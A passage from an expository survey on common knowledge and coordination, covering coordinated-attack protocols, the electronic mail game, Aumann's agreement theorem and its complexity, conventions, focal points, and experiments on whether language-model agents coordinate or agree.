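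Their setting has R rounds and an adversary who chooses which messages arrive in each round. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, spells out the crucial assumption that these choices do not depend on the agents' coin tosses. The adversary might see that messages are passing, but he must not be able to read them. Each agent starts out willing or unwilling to attack and has to decide at the end of round R. The protocol must satisfy three conditions:

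- If any agent is unwilling, nobody attacks.
- If all are willing and every message arrives, all of them attack.
- Whatever the adversary does, the probability that some attack and others do not is at most a small number δ.

The protocol works like this:

1. One agent draws a secret number k, called the key, from 1 to R, with each number equally likely. It includes the key in its messages.
2. In every round, each agent sends the others everything it has learned.
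3. Each agent keeps track of its level, which starts at 0. The level becomes 1 when the agent has heard from all the others, directly or indirectly. It becomes n + 1 when the agent learns that all the others have reached level n.
4. After the last round, an agent attacks if it knows the key, knows that everyone is willing and has a level of at least k.

An agent's level measures the depth of its nested knowledge. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Knight, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) proves that an agent has level n exactly when it knows E^(n−1) of the facts about who is willing but does not know E^n of them, where E^n means "everyone knows" repeated n times. At level 1 the agent knows these facts, at level 2 it knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Each agent therefore attacks if its nested knowledge reaches the depth set by the key.

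Suppose two willing generals have ten rounds. Every message arrives in the first six, only A's message to B arrives in the seventh, and nothing arrives after that. A finishes at level 6 and B at level 7. Both attack if the key is 6 or less, and neither attacks if it is 8 or more. B attacks alone only if the key is exactly 7, which has a 1 in 10 chance.

No other choice by the adversary can raise the probability of disagreement above 1/R. An agent reaches level n + 1 only after all the others have reached level n, so the final levels never differ by more than one. This means at most one value of the key can make the agents disagree, and the adversary does not know the key.

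Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can get below 1/(R + 1), which left a small gap. Knight and colleagues closed it in 2026 by proving that 1/R is the best possible. Their proof follows a chain of situations that one agent or the other cannot tell apart. For two willing generals it goes as follows:

1. If no message arrives, neither general can rule out that the other is unwilling. Each attacks with probability 0.
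2. Now let B receive A's first message, with nothing else arriving. A has the same information as before, so A still attacks with probability 0. B's probability of attacking can exceed A's by at most δ, because the generals disagree whenever B attacks and A does not.
3. Next, let both first messages arrive and nothing after them. B has the same information as in step 2, so B attacks with probability at most δ. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives the same limit for A.
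4. Each further round of delivered messages raises the limit by another δ. After R complete rounds it is Rδ. But then every message has arrived and both generals must attack for certain, so Rδ is at least 1, and δ is at least 1/R.

The bound applies to the worst pattern of deliveries. If every message arrives, the generals never disagree. Under this bound, limiting the chance of disagreement to 1% takes 100 rounds, and limiting it to 0.1% takes 1,000.

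Independent random losses are far easier to deal with. Suppose each general announces in every round whether he is willing to attack, and attacks if he is willing and has received at least one message that the other is too. They disagree only if exactly one of them receives nothing in all R rounds. If each message is lost with probability 0.1, the chance of this after ten rounds is about 2 in 10 billion, compared with 1 in 10 against the adversary. But the adversary can defeat this simple protocol every time by letting a single message through. A broken cable that stopped all messages in one direction could have the same effect, so the small figure holds only if losses are independent.

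Knight and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which the adversary must let at least one message through in each round. The same method gives a lower bound that shrinks as fast as 1/3^R, so much better protocols may be possible, but they do not present one that reaches this bound.

The 1/R guarantee holds before anyone knows the key, and it assumes that every agent follows the rule to the end. An agent whose level equals the key knows that it may attack alone. If it stays in camp to avoid that risk, an agent one level higher has the same reason to stay, and the reasoning repeats level by level, as in the electronic mail game. The protocol therefore suits programs that carry out a fixed rule better than agents that reconsider the rule once they know the key.

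### Doubts about the other agent's rationality

The agents in the electronic mail game rely on each other's rationality at every step. In step 3, A assumes that B will choose the better option. In step 4, B assumes that A assumes this, and so on. Lederman argues that at least one of the model's assumptions of common knowledge must be false. He stays neutral about which one, but uses common knowledge of rationality as his example. He thinks it would be bizarre for two generals to exchange seventeen messages and then stay in camp. A general who has received his fourth message knows that the other has received three, and may reason that any sensible person would attack after three. The general can then attack even though he accepts that they lack common knowledge of the plan.

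Lederman calls a general rational if he attacks only when he believes that the other will attack. If the generals are rational and have common belief that they are, they attack only if they have common belief that they will. (The proof also assumes common belief that a general who attacks believes that he is attacking.) But if their belief in each other's rationality extends only to some finite depth, however great, both may be rational and attack without common belief that they will. This is because, at some higher level of belief, they allow for the possibility that one of them is a fanatic who would attack regardless.

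His model of the electronic mail game is a numerical example of this. The payoffs are 1 for acting together, −2 for acting alone and 0 for the safe option, so the required confidence is 2/3. The loss rate is again 0.1. Some versions of A are irrational and act after sending a single message, although they expect to lose by it. One version of B assigns a probability of 0.6 to facing such an A and 0.4 to facing a rational A that acts after sending two messages. After sending one message, this B has a confidence of about 0.79 that A will act (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.47). This is above 2/3, so it is rational for B to act. Other rational agents think they may be facing this B, so they can act after two messages.

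A probability of 0.6 is a lot of doubt, and a slight doubt would not be enough. With these payoffs, the first rational agent to act must assign a probability of at least 0.37 to its partner being irrational. This doubt can lie several levels up in the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs, so the actual agents can still be certain of each other's rationality.

*Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* (Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. It builds on work by Weinstein and Yildiz, who showed that the electronic mail game is one example of a wider pattern: whenever an agent has several reasonable actions, some change in its beliefs at very high levels leaves only one. Germano and colleagues find that this remains true if the agents' confidence in each other's rationality is high enough at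 every level. If that confidence fades towards zero at higher levels, the reasoning fails after enough messages, and joint action is again one of the reasonable choices.

In the stag hunt with a hare worth 6 and a loss rate of 0.1, the agents still take the hare as long as each is more than 76% confident of the other's rationality, at every level. Whether dropping common knowledge of rationality makes joint action reasonable therefore depends on how much doubt replaces it.

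People may well have that much doubt. In experiments with similar games, they often act after a few messages, and Lederman notes that the most popular models of their behaviour assume they reason only a few steps ahead. Rubinstein suspected that the conflict with intuition arises because people do not reason by mathematical induction.

Whether common knowledge of rationality belongs in the theory of ideal agents is a separate question. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* sets Lederman's solution aside by treating ideally rational people and ordinary people as separate cases, and keeps common knowledge for the ideal ones. Lederman had already argued that even an ideal agent need not be certain that others are ideal. Decision theory may require certainty about the laws of logic, but another agent's rationality is a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. He also accepts that rational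 generals with common belief in their rationality could not attack. His argument is consistent with Halpern and Moses's theorem, which is about protocols that guarantee a joint attack, because his generals have no guarantee.

Software agents may be closer to the ideal case than people are. A designer can give two programs the same rule, "choose the action with the highest average payoff", and build knowledge of this into both. They then have the common knowledge of rationality that Lederman thinks people lack. With endless automatic confirmations and a hare worth 6, they would never catch a stag. The designer can prevent this by switching off the confirmations, without making the programs less rational.

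## What common knowledge of opinions implies: Aumann's agreement theorem

The generals need common knowledge of a plan, but agents can also have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge what probability each now gives to some event, then their current probabilities for that event must be equal. This holds even if their evidence is quite different and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

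### The theorem and its proof

Let Ann's probability for an event A be q₁ and Bob's q₂. The theorem has four premises:

1. Ann and Bob have a common prior, a single probability distribution p over the possible states of the world.
2. They update exactly. Each learns which block of their own partition contains the actual state, and conditions p on that block. If Ann's block is P, her probability for A is p(A and P)/p(P).
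3. The partitions are common knowledge, so each knows what the other would have learned in any given state.
4. It is common knowledge that Ann's probability is q₁ and Bob's is q₂.

Aumann argues that the third premise costs nothing, because a full description of a state already includes what each person learns in it.

For the proof, let S be the set of all states that chains of indistinguishable situations connect to the actual one. Ann's blocks divide S into parts that don't overlap. Because her probability is common knowledge, it is q₁ in every one of these blocks. A therefore makes up the same share, q₁, of the probability in each block, and so of the probability in S as a whole:

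p(A and S) = q₁ × p(S)

Bob's blocks also divide S, so the same argument gives p(A and S) = q₂ × p(S). Since p(S) is greater than zero, q₁ = q₂.

The same arithmetic applies to pupils in a school. If 10% of every class is left-handed, then 10% of the school is left-handed. If every pupil also belongs to exactly one sports team, and every team has the same share of left-handers, that share must also be 10%.

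The proof needs both a common prior and common knowledge of the opinions. With different priors, Ann and Bob would measure A's share of S with different distributions. If their opinions were not common knowledge, Ann's probability could be q₁ in some blocks of S and a different value in others. Exact simultaneity matters less, since Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of the theorem for their event-based common knowledge.

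### How a conversation leads to agreement

Ann and Bob can disagree even when each knows the other's opinion. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event A is {1, 4}. Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Bob learns only whether it is 4, so his blocks are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The actual state is 1, so Ann's probability for A is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3.

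Ann and Bob each know the other's probability for A. Ann's is 1/2 in both of her blocks, so Bob can work it out, and in states 1 and 2 Ann knows that Bob's is 1/3. But Bob can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Ann couldn't rule out state 4, where Bob would be certain of A. Bob's probability is therefore not common knowledge, so the two can disagree.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that people in this position can reach agreement by taking turns to announce their current probabilities. Here the conversation goes as follows:

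| Announcement | What it reveals | States not publicly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say 1/2 in every state | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob: 1/3 | The state is not 4, where he would have said 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ann: 1/2 | The state is not 3, where she would now have said 0 | 1, 2 |
| Bob: 1/2 | Nothing new, but he now agrees with Ann | 1, 2 |

Ann gives the same number twice, but Bob learns something only from the second time. If Ann had started with {3, 4}, she would have known after Bob's announcement that the state was 3 and that A was false. The muddy children learn from each other's "no" in the same way.

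Such a conversation must end in agreement if the partitions are finite. Each informative announcement rules out at least one state, and this can happen only finitely many times. When no further announcement would rule anything out, both probabilities are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

Reaching agreement can take many steps. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct an example in which both agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. So the agents may be making progress toward agreement even while their stated probabilities stay the same.

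They also show that such examples are rare. With probability 1, the agents need only a single step to reach the probability they would have reached by pooling all their information. To see why, suppose the four states in the example instead have probabilities 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Ann's probability for A is then 0.52 in {1, 2} and 0.50 in {3, 4}, so Bob learns which block she is in from her first announcement and moves to 0.52 at once. But this depends on Ann announcing precise numbers. If she rounds to one decimal place, she says 0.5 in both cases and Bob learns nothing.

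In practice people rarely know what evidence lies behind someone else's probability. Aumann imagines two people who separately toss the same coin. They don't know its bias and initially consider every bias equally likely. One gets heads in three of four tosses and the other in one of four, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. They could have reached the same probabilities after a single toss each. If neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses, and they may still disagree after exchanging probabilities once. The theorem implies that if they keep exchanging revised probabilities, they will eventually agree.

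### How many messages agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how long such conversations last. He proved that honest, rational people can agree without talking for an absurdly long time. He had suspected that the time required was what kept them from agreeing.

Suppose Ann and Bob want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. They (ε, δ)-agree if their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ. Aaronson shows that they reach this after at most

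1/(δε²)

messages if they take turns to announce their estimates. For estimates within 0.1 of each other with probability 90%, the limit is 1,000 messages. For estimates within 1/4 with probability 3/4, it is 64. The limit doesn't depend on how much Ann and Bob know.

The proof follows the average of the squared estimates over all possible states. Suppose Ann announces 0.5, and Bob then moves to 0.3 or 0.7, depending on what else he knows. Because he takes her number into account and shares her prior, his possible new estimates must average 0.5. Their squares average 0.29, compared with 0.25 for hers, and the difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap of 0.2. In general:

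average of Bob's squared estimate = average of Ann's squared estimate + average squared gap

As long as the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each message therefore raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, because it is taken over squares of numbers between 0 and 1, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

Ann and Bob don't need to send exact numbers. Both can compute the estimate of an outsider who shares their prior and hears only their conversation. If each says only whether their own estimate is well above, well below or close to the outsider's, a constant multiple of 1/(δε²) messages is still enough. For N agents in a network where a message can get from any agent to any other in at most d steps, the number of messages is on the order of Nd²/(δε²).

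Taking turns is not always the fastest method. Aaronson describes cases in which it needs almost 1/ε² messages, although two short messages with deliberately added noise would be enough. The best lower bound he could prove for all methods is only on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

Human arguments are very different. If Bob says the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 is 5%, and Ann replies that it is 90%, the averaging rule implies that she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, but hardly anyone expects that when they start an argument.

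The guarantee also depends on the agents' prior, since δ is a probability under that prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the actual state may be one in which the agents keep disagreeing, even though the prior makes such states rare. Aaronson says the theorem really shows that both agents enter the conversation expecting to agree.

### What each message costs to compute

Even a short conversation can be impossible to carry out, because each message may take a huge amount of computation. To announce an estimate, Ann has to average over every state consistent with her evidence and everything said so far. If 10,000 bits describe the world, there are 2^10,000 possible states.

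Aaronson gives a procedure for agents with limited computing power. It assumes they can evaluate the quantity in any state and draw random states from any block of either agent's initial partition. Each agent estimates its averages from these samples and adds a little random noise to its messages. Without the noise, a tiny sampling error could change which message the agent sends. An observer who knew the agents' evidence and read the transcript could hardly tell the agents from perfect reasoners.

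The number of samples does not depend on the size of the world either, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 0.1, the exponent is already on the order of a billion, and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical. His result therefore shows that agreement needs few messages, but the computation remains far from feasible.

### Calibration instead of a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior and exact updating with a condition that an observer can check against a record of predictions. In its example, a doctor works with a predictive model that was trained on far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day they take turns predicting the outcome of a new case until their predictions are within ε of each other.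 They then learn the actual outcome.

The model is "conversation-calibrated" if, in every round and for every number the doctor might say, each probability it replies with matches how often the outcome occurs. For example, on the days when the doctor said 60% in a certain round and the model replied with 70%, the outcome must have occurred 70% of the time. The doctor has to meet the same condition when replying to the model. A perfect reasoner with a correct prior meets it automatically, but an agent can also meet it without having a prior.

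If both are conversation-calibrated, then over a long enough series of days they agree within the following number of rounds on all but a fraction δ of them:

| What they try to agree on | Limit on rounds | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| The probabilities of d outcomes | d/(ε²δ) | 5,000 for d = 5 |
| The best action for the doctor | 1/(εδ) | 100 |
| One number, among n parties | 2n/(ε²δ) | 10,000 for n = 5 |

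The limit for one number matches Aaronson's and follows from a similar argument. If the model is calibrated given the doctor's last number and still differs from it by more than ε, the model's average squared error must be lower than the doctor's by more than ε². Squared error can't fall below zero, so such differences must eventually become rare. The calibration condition here involves actual outcomes, unlike in Aaronson's setting, so the conversation also makes the predictions more accurate, and longer conversations improve them more.

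To agree on an action, the doctor and the model only have to tell each other which treatment they would choose. They stop when each estimates that the other's choice is within ε of the best one.

Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for making any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. But the doctor must be calibrated as well, and the method doesn't ensure that. It also needs many cases, with the outcome revealed after each, so it cannot help two agents who discuss a single question once, or a question whose answer is never revealed. For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues must again assume perfect reasoners with a common and correct prior.

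They suggest that their approach might help explain why language models that debate a question often reach a consensus and become more accurate. But such models exchange arguments in ordinary language, and what they write doesn't have to meet any formal calibration condition.

### Agreement between humans and AI systems

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treated aligning AI systems with human preferences as a problem of reaching agreement. In the revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), N agents, some human and some artificial, must agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy. Each objective has D possible states and a function that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents' expected scores must come within ε of each other with high probability. The agents may start from different priors,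 but their partitions are still common knowledge.

Agents with unlimited computing power can do this with a number of messages of the order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The agents first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior. They then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's procedure. So they need not begin with a common prior, but they must be willing to accept one they construct along the way.

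For two agents and one objective, the total is of the order D + 1/(ε²δ²). Aaronson's limit does not contain D, so different priors can make the length of the conversation depend on the number of possible states of the world. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough for over a billion states.

For one class of protocols, Nayebi proves that some dependence on D is unavoidable. In some cases, such protocols need at least the order of

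MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. These protocols must establish a common prior in a particular way, and each bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by only a limited factor. A message that is possible in one state and impossible in another therefore doesn't qualify, although it is the most direct way to rule out a state.

The lower bound for all protocols is only on the order of MN² log(1/ε). Nayebi concludes from it that aligning AI systems with "all human values" is intractable and that designers should choose a small set of objectives. But the bound is small for moderate numbers of objectives and agents. With 100 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, it is roughly 66,000 bits, up to a constant factor, which is less than the text of a short article. It becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous, as when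 every state has its own objective.

Limited computing power is a more serious obstacle. Nayebi extends Aaronson's sampling procedure and calculates how many steps it takes for two agents with a common prior and one objective to meet a very loose standard, ε = δ = 1/2. The number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. However, this figure is for one general procedure, and a method that exploits the structure of a particular task could take far fewer steps.

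Sampling can also miss disagreements about rare events. If two agents' priors differ only on an event that occurs once in a million cases, they need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi argues that agents with limited samples will inevitably overlook some rare but harmful states, so human overseers should focus on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

### How far AI agents meet the premises

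A designer can give two programs the same explicit prior and build knowledge of this into both, but language-model agents have no explicit prior. Two copies of one model come closest to sharing a prior, since the same text gives both the same probabilities for what to write next. But these probabilities reflect a prior in Aumann's sense only if the model's answers to different evidence all fit a single probability distribution. The answers don't fit one if the model's estimate depends on which of two documents it reads first, even though the order carries no information.

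Models from different companies raise an older dispute about the common prior. Aumann took this assumption from John Harsanyi, who held that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. But he didn't consider this conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic errors.

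Aaronson asks what could have caused two people's priors to differ. Whatever the cause, they presumably had the same prior before it, so the difference comes from experience. He also asks why anyone should favour their own prior if they have it only by accident.

For language models, this search for causes soon ends. Before a model has read anything, its developers have chosen its architecture and training method, and its initial weights are random numbers. Developers make these choices differently, and nothing guarantees that the results correspond to one prior. If they don't, sharing evidence may not bring the models to agreement. Nielsen and Stewart show that even agents who update perfectly can keep disagreeing, and can even disagree more, as they receive more and more shared evidence.

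Agents must also trust each other's reports. Suppose that in the four-state example Bob truthfully says 1/3, but Ann thinks he would have said this whatever he knew, and Bob knows she thinks so. His report doesn't let her rule out state 4, so she would repeat 1/2 in either of her blocks. Bob therefore learns nothing from her reply and stays at 1/3. Ann's distrust has prevented agreement even though neither of them lied. Agents that bargain for different owners often have good reason for such distrust.

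Exact updating is demanding even in this small example. To learn from Ann's second "1/2", Bob must know what she could have observed and work out what she would have said in each case. A language-model agent would have to do the same for every document its partner might have read. If it treats a repeated number only as a sign that its partner's estimate hasn't changed, it misses the information the repetition carries.

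Agents can also reach the same number without learning anything. If one copies the other's last estimate, they agree after one message. Aaronson notes that two agents who ignored their evidence and always said 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. So when language models settle on one number in an experiment, their agreement alone does not show that they have combined what they know.

### Agents can agree and be wrong

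Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin, see only their own result and consider the event that the two results match. Whatever they see, each assigns this event a probability of 1/2, so their opinions agree and are common knowledge from the start. Announcing these probabilities repeatedly would never reveal whether the results match, but if either told the other their result, the other would know.

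Aumann's theorem does not guarantee that the shared prior is correct. Two copies of a model that learned the same false claim in training can immediately agree on it with great confidence.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons et al., 2026) shows how low the payoff can be when agents agree. It studies games in which two agents make separate observations, someone takes an action, and everyone receives the same payoff, between −1 and 1. Let c be the smallest number of bits that any protocol needs for the best possible decisions. In some games, the agents agree on the best action at once but receive a payoff of at most 2^(−c/2), which is about 0.03 for c = 10.

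Early agreement may also be temporary. Aaronson's limit applies to the first time the agents agree, and he points out that a later message can make them disagree violently again. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore define "lasting agreement", after which the chosen action never changes. Lasting agreement guarantees a payoff of at least 2^(−c/2), but in some games reaching it takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. In those games, the agents could tell each other exactly what they had observed using exponentially fewer bits.

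Agreement does imply a good decision under some conditions, such as when the agents' observations are substitutes, which roughly means that each observation is less useful to someone who already has the other. The two coin tosses are the opposite case, since neither is useful alone.

Bedaywi and colleagues propose searching directly for a short, useful protocol instead of relying on agreement to produce one. If the agents know the joint distribution of their observations, an efficient algorithm can find a protocol that comes within ε of any achievable payoff. The number of bits the protocol uses grows exponentially with the minimum needed for that payoff, but not with the number of possible observations.

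### Agreeing on a probability and acting together

Agreement in belief does not settle what agents will do. Suppose two stag hunters have common knowledge that a stag is in the forest with probability 0.9 and that a hare is worth 3. Both hunting the stag and both taking the hare are still equilibria, and agreeing about the stag gives the hunters no way to choose between them. The doctor and the model avoid this problem because they only have to agree on one person's action.

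Approximate agreement can lead to a mismatch. If a hare is worth 6, an agent that expects its partner to hunt should join in only if it believes the stag is present with probability at least 0.6. Suppose that after a long conversation Ann's estimate is 0.61 and Bob's is 0.59, and each expects the other to hunt. Ann hunts the stag, Bob takes the hare, and Ann gets nothing. A smaller ε makes such cases less likely but does not rule them out.

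Agents can also coordinate without agreeing about the world. Two drivers may disagree about whether keeping left is safer than keeping right, and still both keep left because each expects the other to.

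## Coordination without direct messages: conventions, focal points and shared records

Drivers who all keep left have usually never discussed it. Each has seen others keep left and expects them to continue. David Lewis called such a practice a convention and included common knowledge in its definition.

### Lewis's definition of a convention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces his best-known version, from 1969. It concerns a regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if the following statements are true in every instance of the situation, and if their truth is common knowledge in the group:

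1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it.

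The fourth statement asks for more than an equilibrium, in which a driver who keeps left has no reason to switch. The driver must also want the last remaining driver to keep left. The fifth makes conventions arbitrary, since keeping right would have worked just as well. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls this account and the work that followed it arguably still the received view in philosophy. But critics have attacked almost every part of the account. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language seems to be a convention, but they don't know of any alternative, so the fifth statement is not common knowledge among them.

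### Conventions by adaptation alone

Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, argues that requiring conventions to be common knowledge would exclude almost every convention real societies rely on. In Aumann's theory, a fact becomes common knowledge only through a public event. Two people can watch each other observe something, but all the drivers in a country never can. They still keep to the same side of the road, so Binmore drops the requirement.

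Binmore thinks conventions arise and last because individuals adjust to what others do. For example, young birds of some species learn their songs from older birds, and the songs help determine who mates with whom, though the birds don't know this. He also describes an experiment in which pairs of people each demanded a sum of money and got it only if the two demands were compatible. The subjects first played ten rounds against robots that steered each group towards one of four ways of dividing the money, then thirty rounds against random members of their own group. Every group ended at an exact equilibrium, though not all at the same one, and people tended to call their own group's division the fair one.

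In the electronic mail game, the computers reply automatically, and the players may never coordinate however many confirmations arrive. This seems to support Lewis. But when Binmore and Larry Samuelson let the players decide whether to reply, joint action became possible, much as it does when the number of messages is limited. For example, A proposes a stag hunt, B answers "OK" and hunts, and A hunts if the answer arrives. Friends arrange to meet for coffee in the same way. If the channel is reliable enough, neither player can gain by changing plan, even though the plan is not common knowledge. The plan can still fail, because B hunts alone whenever the "OK" gets lost.

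A defender of Lewis can accept all these examples and reply that they are not conventions in his sense. Birdsong is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, but Lewis's definition is meant to pick out the regularities that people also understand as solving one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction, noting that objections to Lewis's account of how people select conventions do not affect his analysis of what conventions are. Binmore answers that the definition then applies only to very small societies and excludes driving on the right, which everyone calls a convention.

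That answer assumes that Lewis meant common knowledge in Aumann's sense. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* interprets him as talking about reasons to believe, which are easier to have. Someone who grew up among drivers who keep left has reason to believe that the others had the same experience and drew the same conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how much the two notions differ. On the weaker reading, Lewis's account probably still covers the drivers, but not the birds.

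### A convention among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language-model agents settle on a convention without anyone organising it. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions in its prompt before choosing, but was not told about a population or how partners were selected.

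With three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 also converged. A version with two letters shows how this happens. Agents repeated a letter after 99.4% of successful first interactions and switched after 97.3% of failed ones.

These agents did not have common knowledge that everyone used the same letter, because they had no information that a wider population existed. An agent that has matched five times has evidence about only those five interactions. So, as Binmore says, a population-wide regularity can arise without the common knowledge that Lewis's definition of convention requires, though a defender of Lewis can again decline to call it a convention. The experiment does not bear on guaranteed joint action, since many early pairs failed to match.

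Agents that refuse to adapt can overturn a convention that formed because other agents adapted to one another. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the same alternative letter, and when there were enough of them, the whole population switched to it. The number needed depended on the model and on which letter the population was already using. Some letters were harder to displace than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them at the start.

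Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the models were reproducing material about such games from their training data. They gave 14 models the payoffs and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted convergence. Barrie and Törnberg also say that the simulation's code drops an agent's other options after a match, which would make convergence trivial. Ashery and colleagues, however, describe agents that choose from the full list every time.

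*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents still have to adapt to whatever choices they encounter. This seems right, since agents can't learn from textbooks on coordination games which of ten letters will win. But the criticism shows that the agents shared more than their prompts.

Even learning from experience requires agents to have something in common. If a partner has chosen F for twenty rounds, an agent can predict F for the next round, but the same record fits the rule "F for twenty rounds, then J", which predicts J. Robert Sugden argues that people can learn a convention only if they already extrapolate in the same way, and that explaining conventions by learning therefore still relies on the idea of an option that stands out.

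### Focal points

Agents that meet only once have no record of past interactions to extrapolate from. Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Such a choice is a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too.

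If two people want to dine together and don't care which of two restaurants they go to, they can't reliably coordinate by reasoning about payoffs alone, because the payoffs favour neither restaurant. Under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of rational choice among equilibria, each picks at random, so they miss each other half the time.

Margaret Gilbert objects that an option's standing out is not in itself a reason to choose it, because one also has to expect others to choose it. Brian Skyrms asks how that expectation could become common knowledge. It doesn't have to, unless the friends need a guarantee. Each has a reason to go to Grand Central if they think it likely enough that the other will go there. Focal points therefore give agents confidence about what others will do, and how much confidence an agent needs depends on the payoffs, as in the stag hunt.

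Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions from two earlier experiments with people, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, each with about 50 participants. Each experiment had 14 multiple-choice questions and three kinds of instruction: just pick an answer, guess what somebody else would pick, or try to match a partner. Their score is the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and unanimous answers to a question with five options score 5.

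The models' advantage over people was greatest when the instruction was simply to pick an answer, and it shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate. On the Amsterdam questions the models remained competitive, but on the Nottingham questions people did clearly better, especially where the obvious answer depended on culture. Matching without trying to is a sign of shared habits rather than expectations about a partner, but it can still produce coordination without any knowledge of the other agent.

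More reasoning did not help. With longer deliberation, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random. Asking the models for the option most salient to humans also made little difference, but asking for the most culturally relevant option brought them up to the human level or above. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families.

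### Copies of one model in a single round

If shared habits help, copies of one model should do best. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play a single round with no messages. The models were told that their counterpart was running the same model, which can make that fact common knowledge if both copies always receive it. The two-player games had two to ten actions. Scores ran from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, and a pair scored 0 if it did as well as in the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy.

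Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best result in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four kinds, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. The eleven smaller open-weight models varied widely. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and a game about contributing to a shared good.

The same Gemma model scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, and so did several others. Two copies with the same tendency have a problem here. If each picks the first of two actions with probability p, they differ with probability

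2p(1 − p)

This is never more than one half, and it is zero if both always pick the same action. Sinishaw and colleagues explain the low scores by the lack of anything to break the tie. That explanation must be incomplete, because GPT-5.6 Luna did well in this game. No pair of agents with identical information and independent random choices could do so on average, so something must have distinguished the copies. The benchmark queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and if the prompts showed these roles, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action" would have been enough.

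The results were worse in games between two teams of two or three agents, which only the open-weight models played. With two actions, the best coordination score was 0.13, which two models reached. With three actions, those two models also fell below 0.

These scores show that agents can often reach a good joint result in one round without communicating. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test other descriptions of the partner, so we can't tell from the scores how much it helped that the models knew their partners were copies of themselves.

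### When the partner is a different model

Agents from different developers may not share any habits. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied how well such agents coordinate without practice or prior communication. One of their games has two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 to remove the wall. Bob sees the light, or the animal if the wall is gone, and guesses which animal it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can instead end the game for a small reward.

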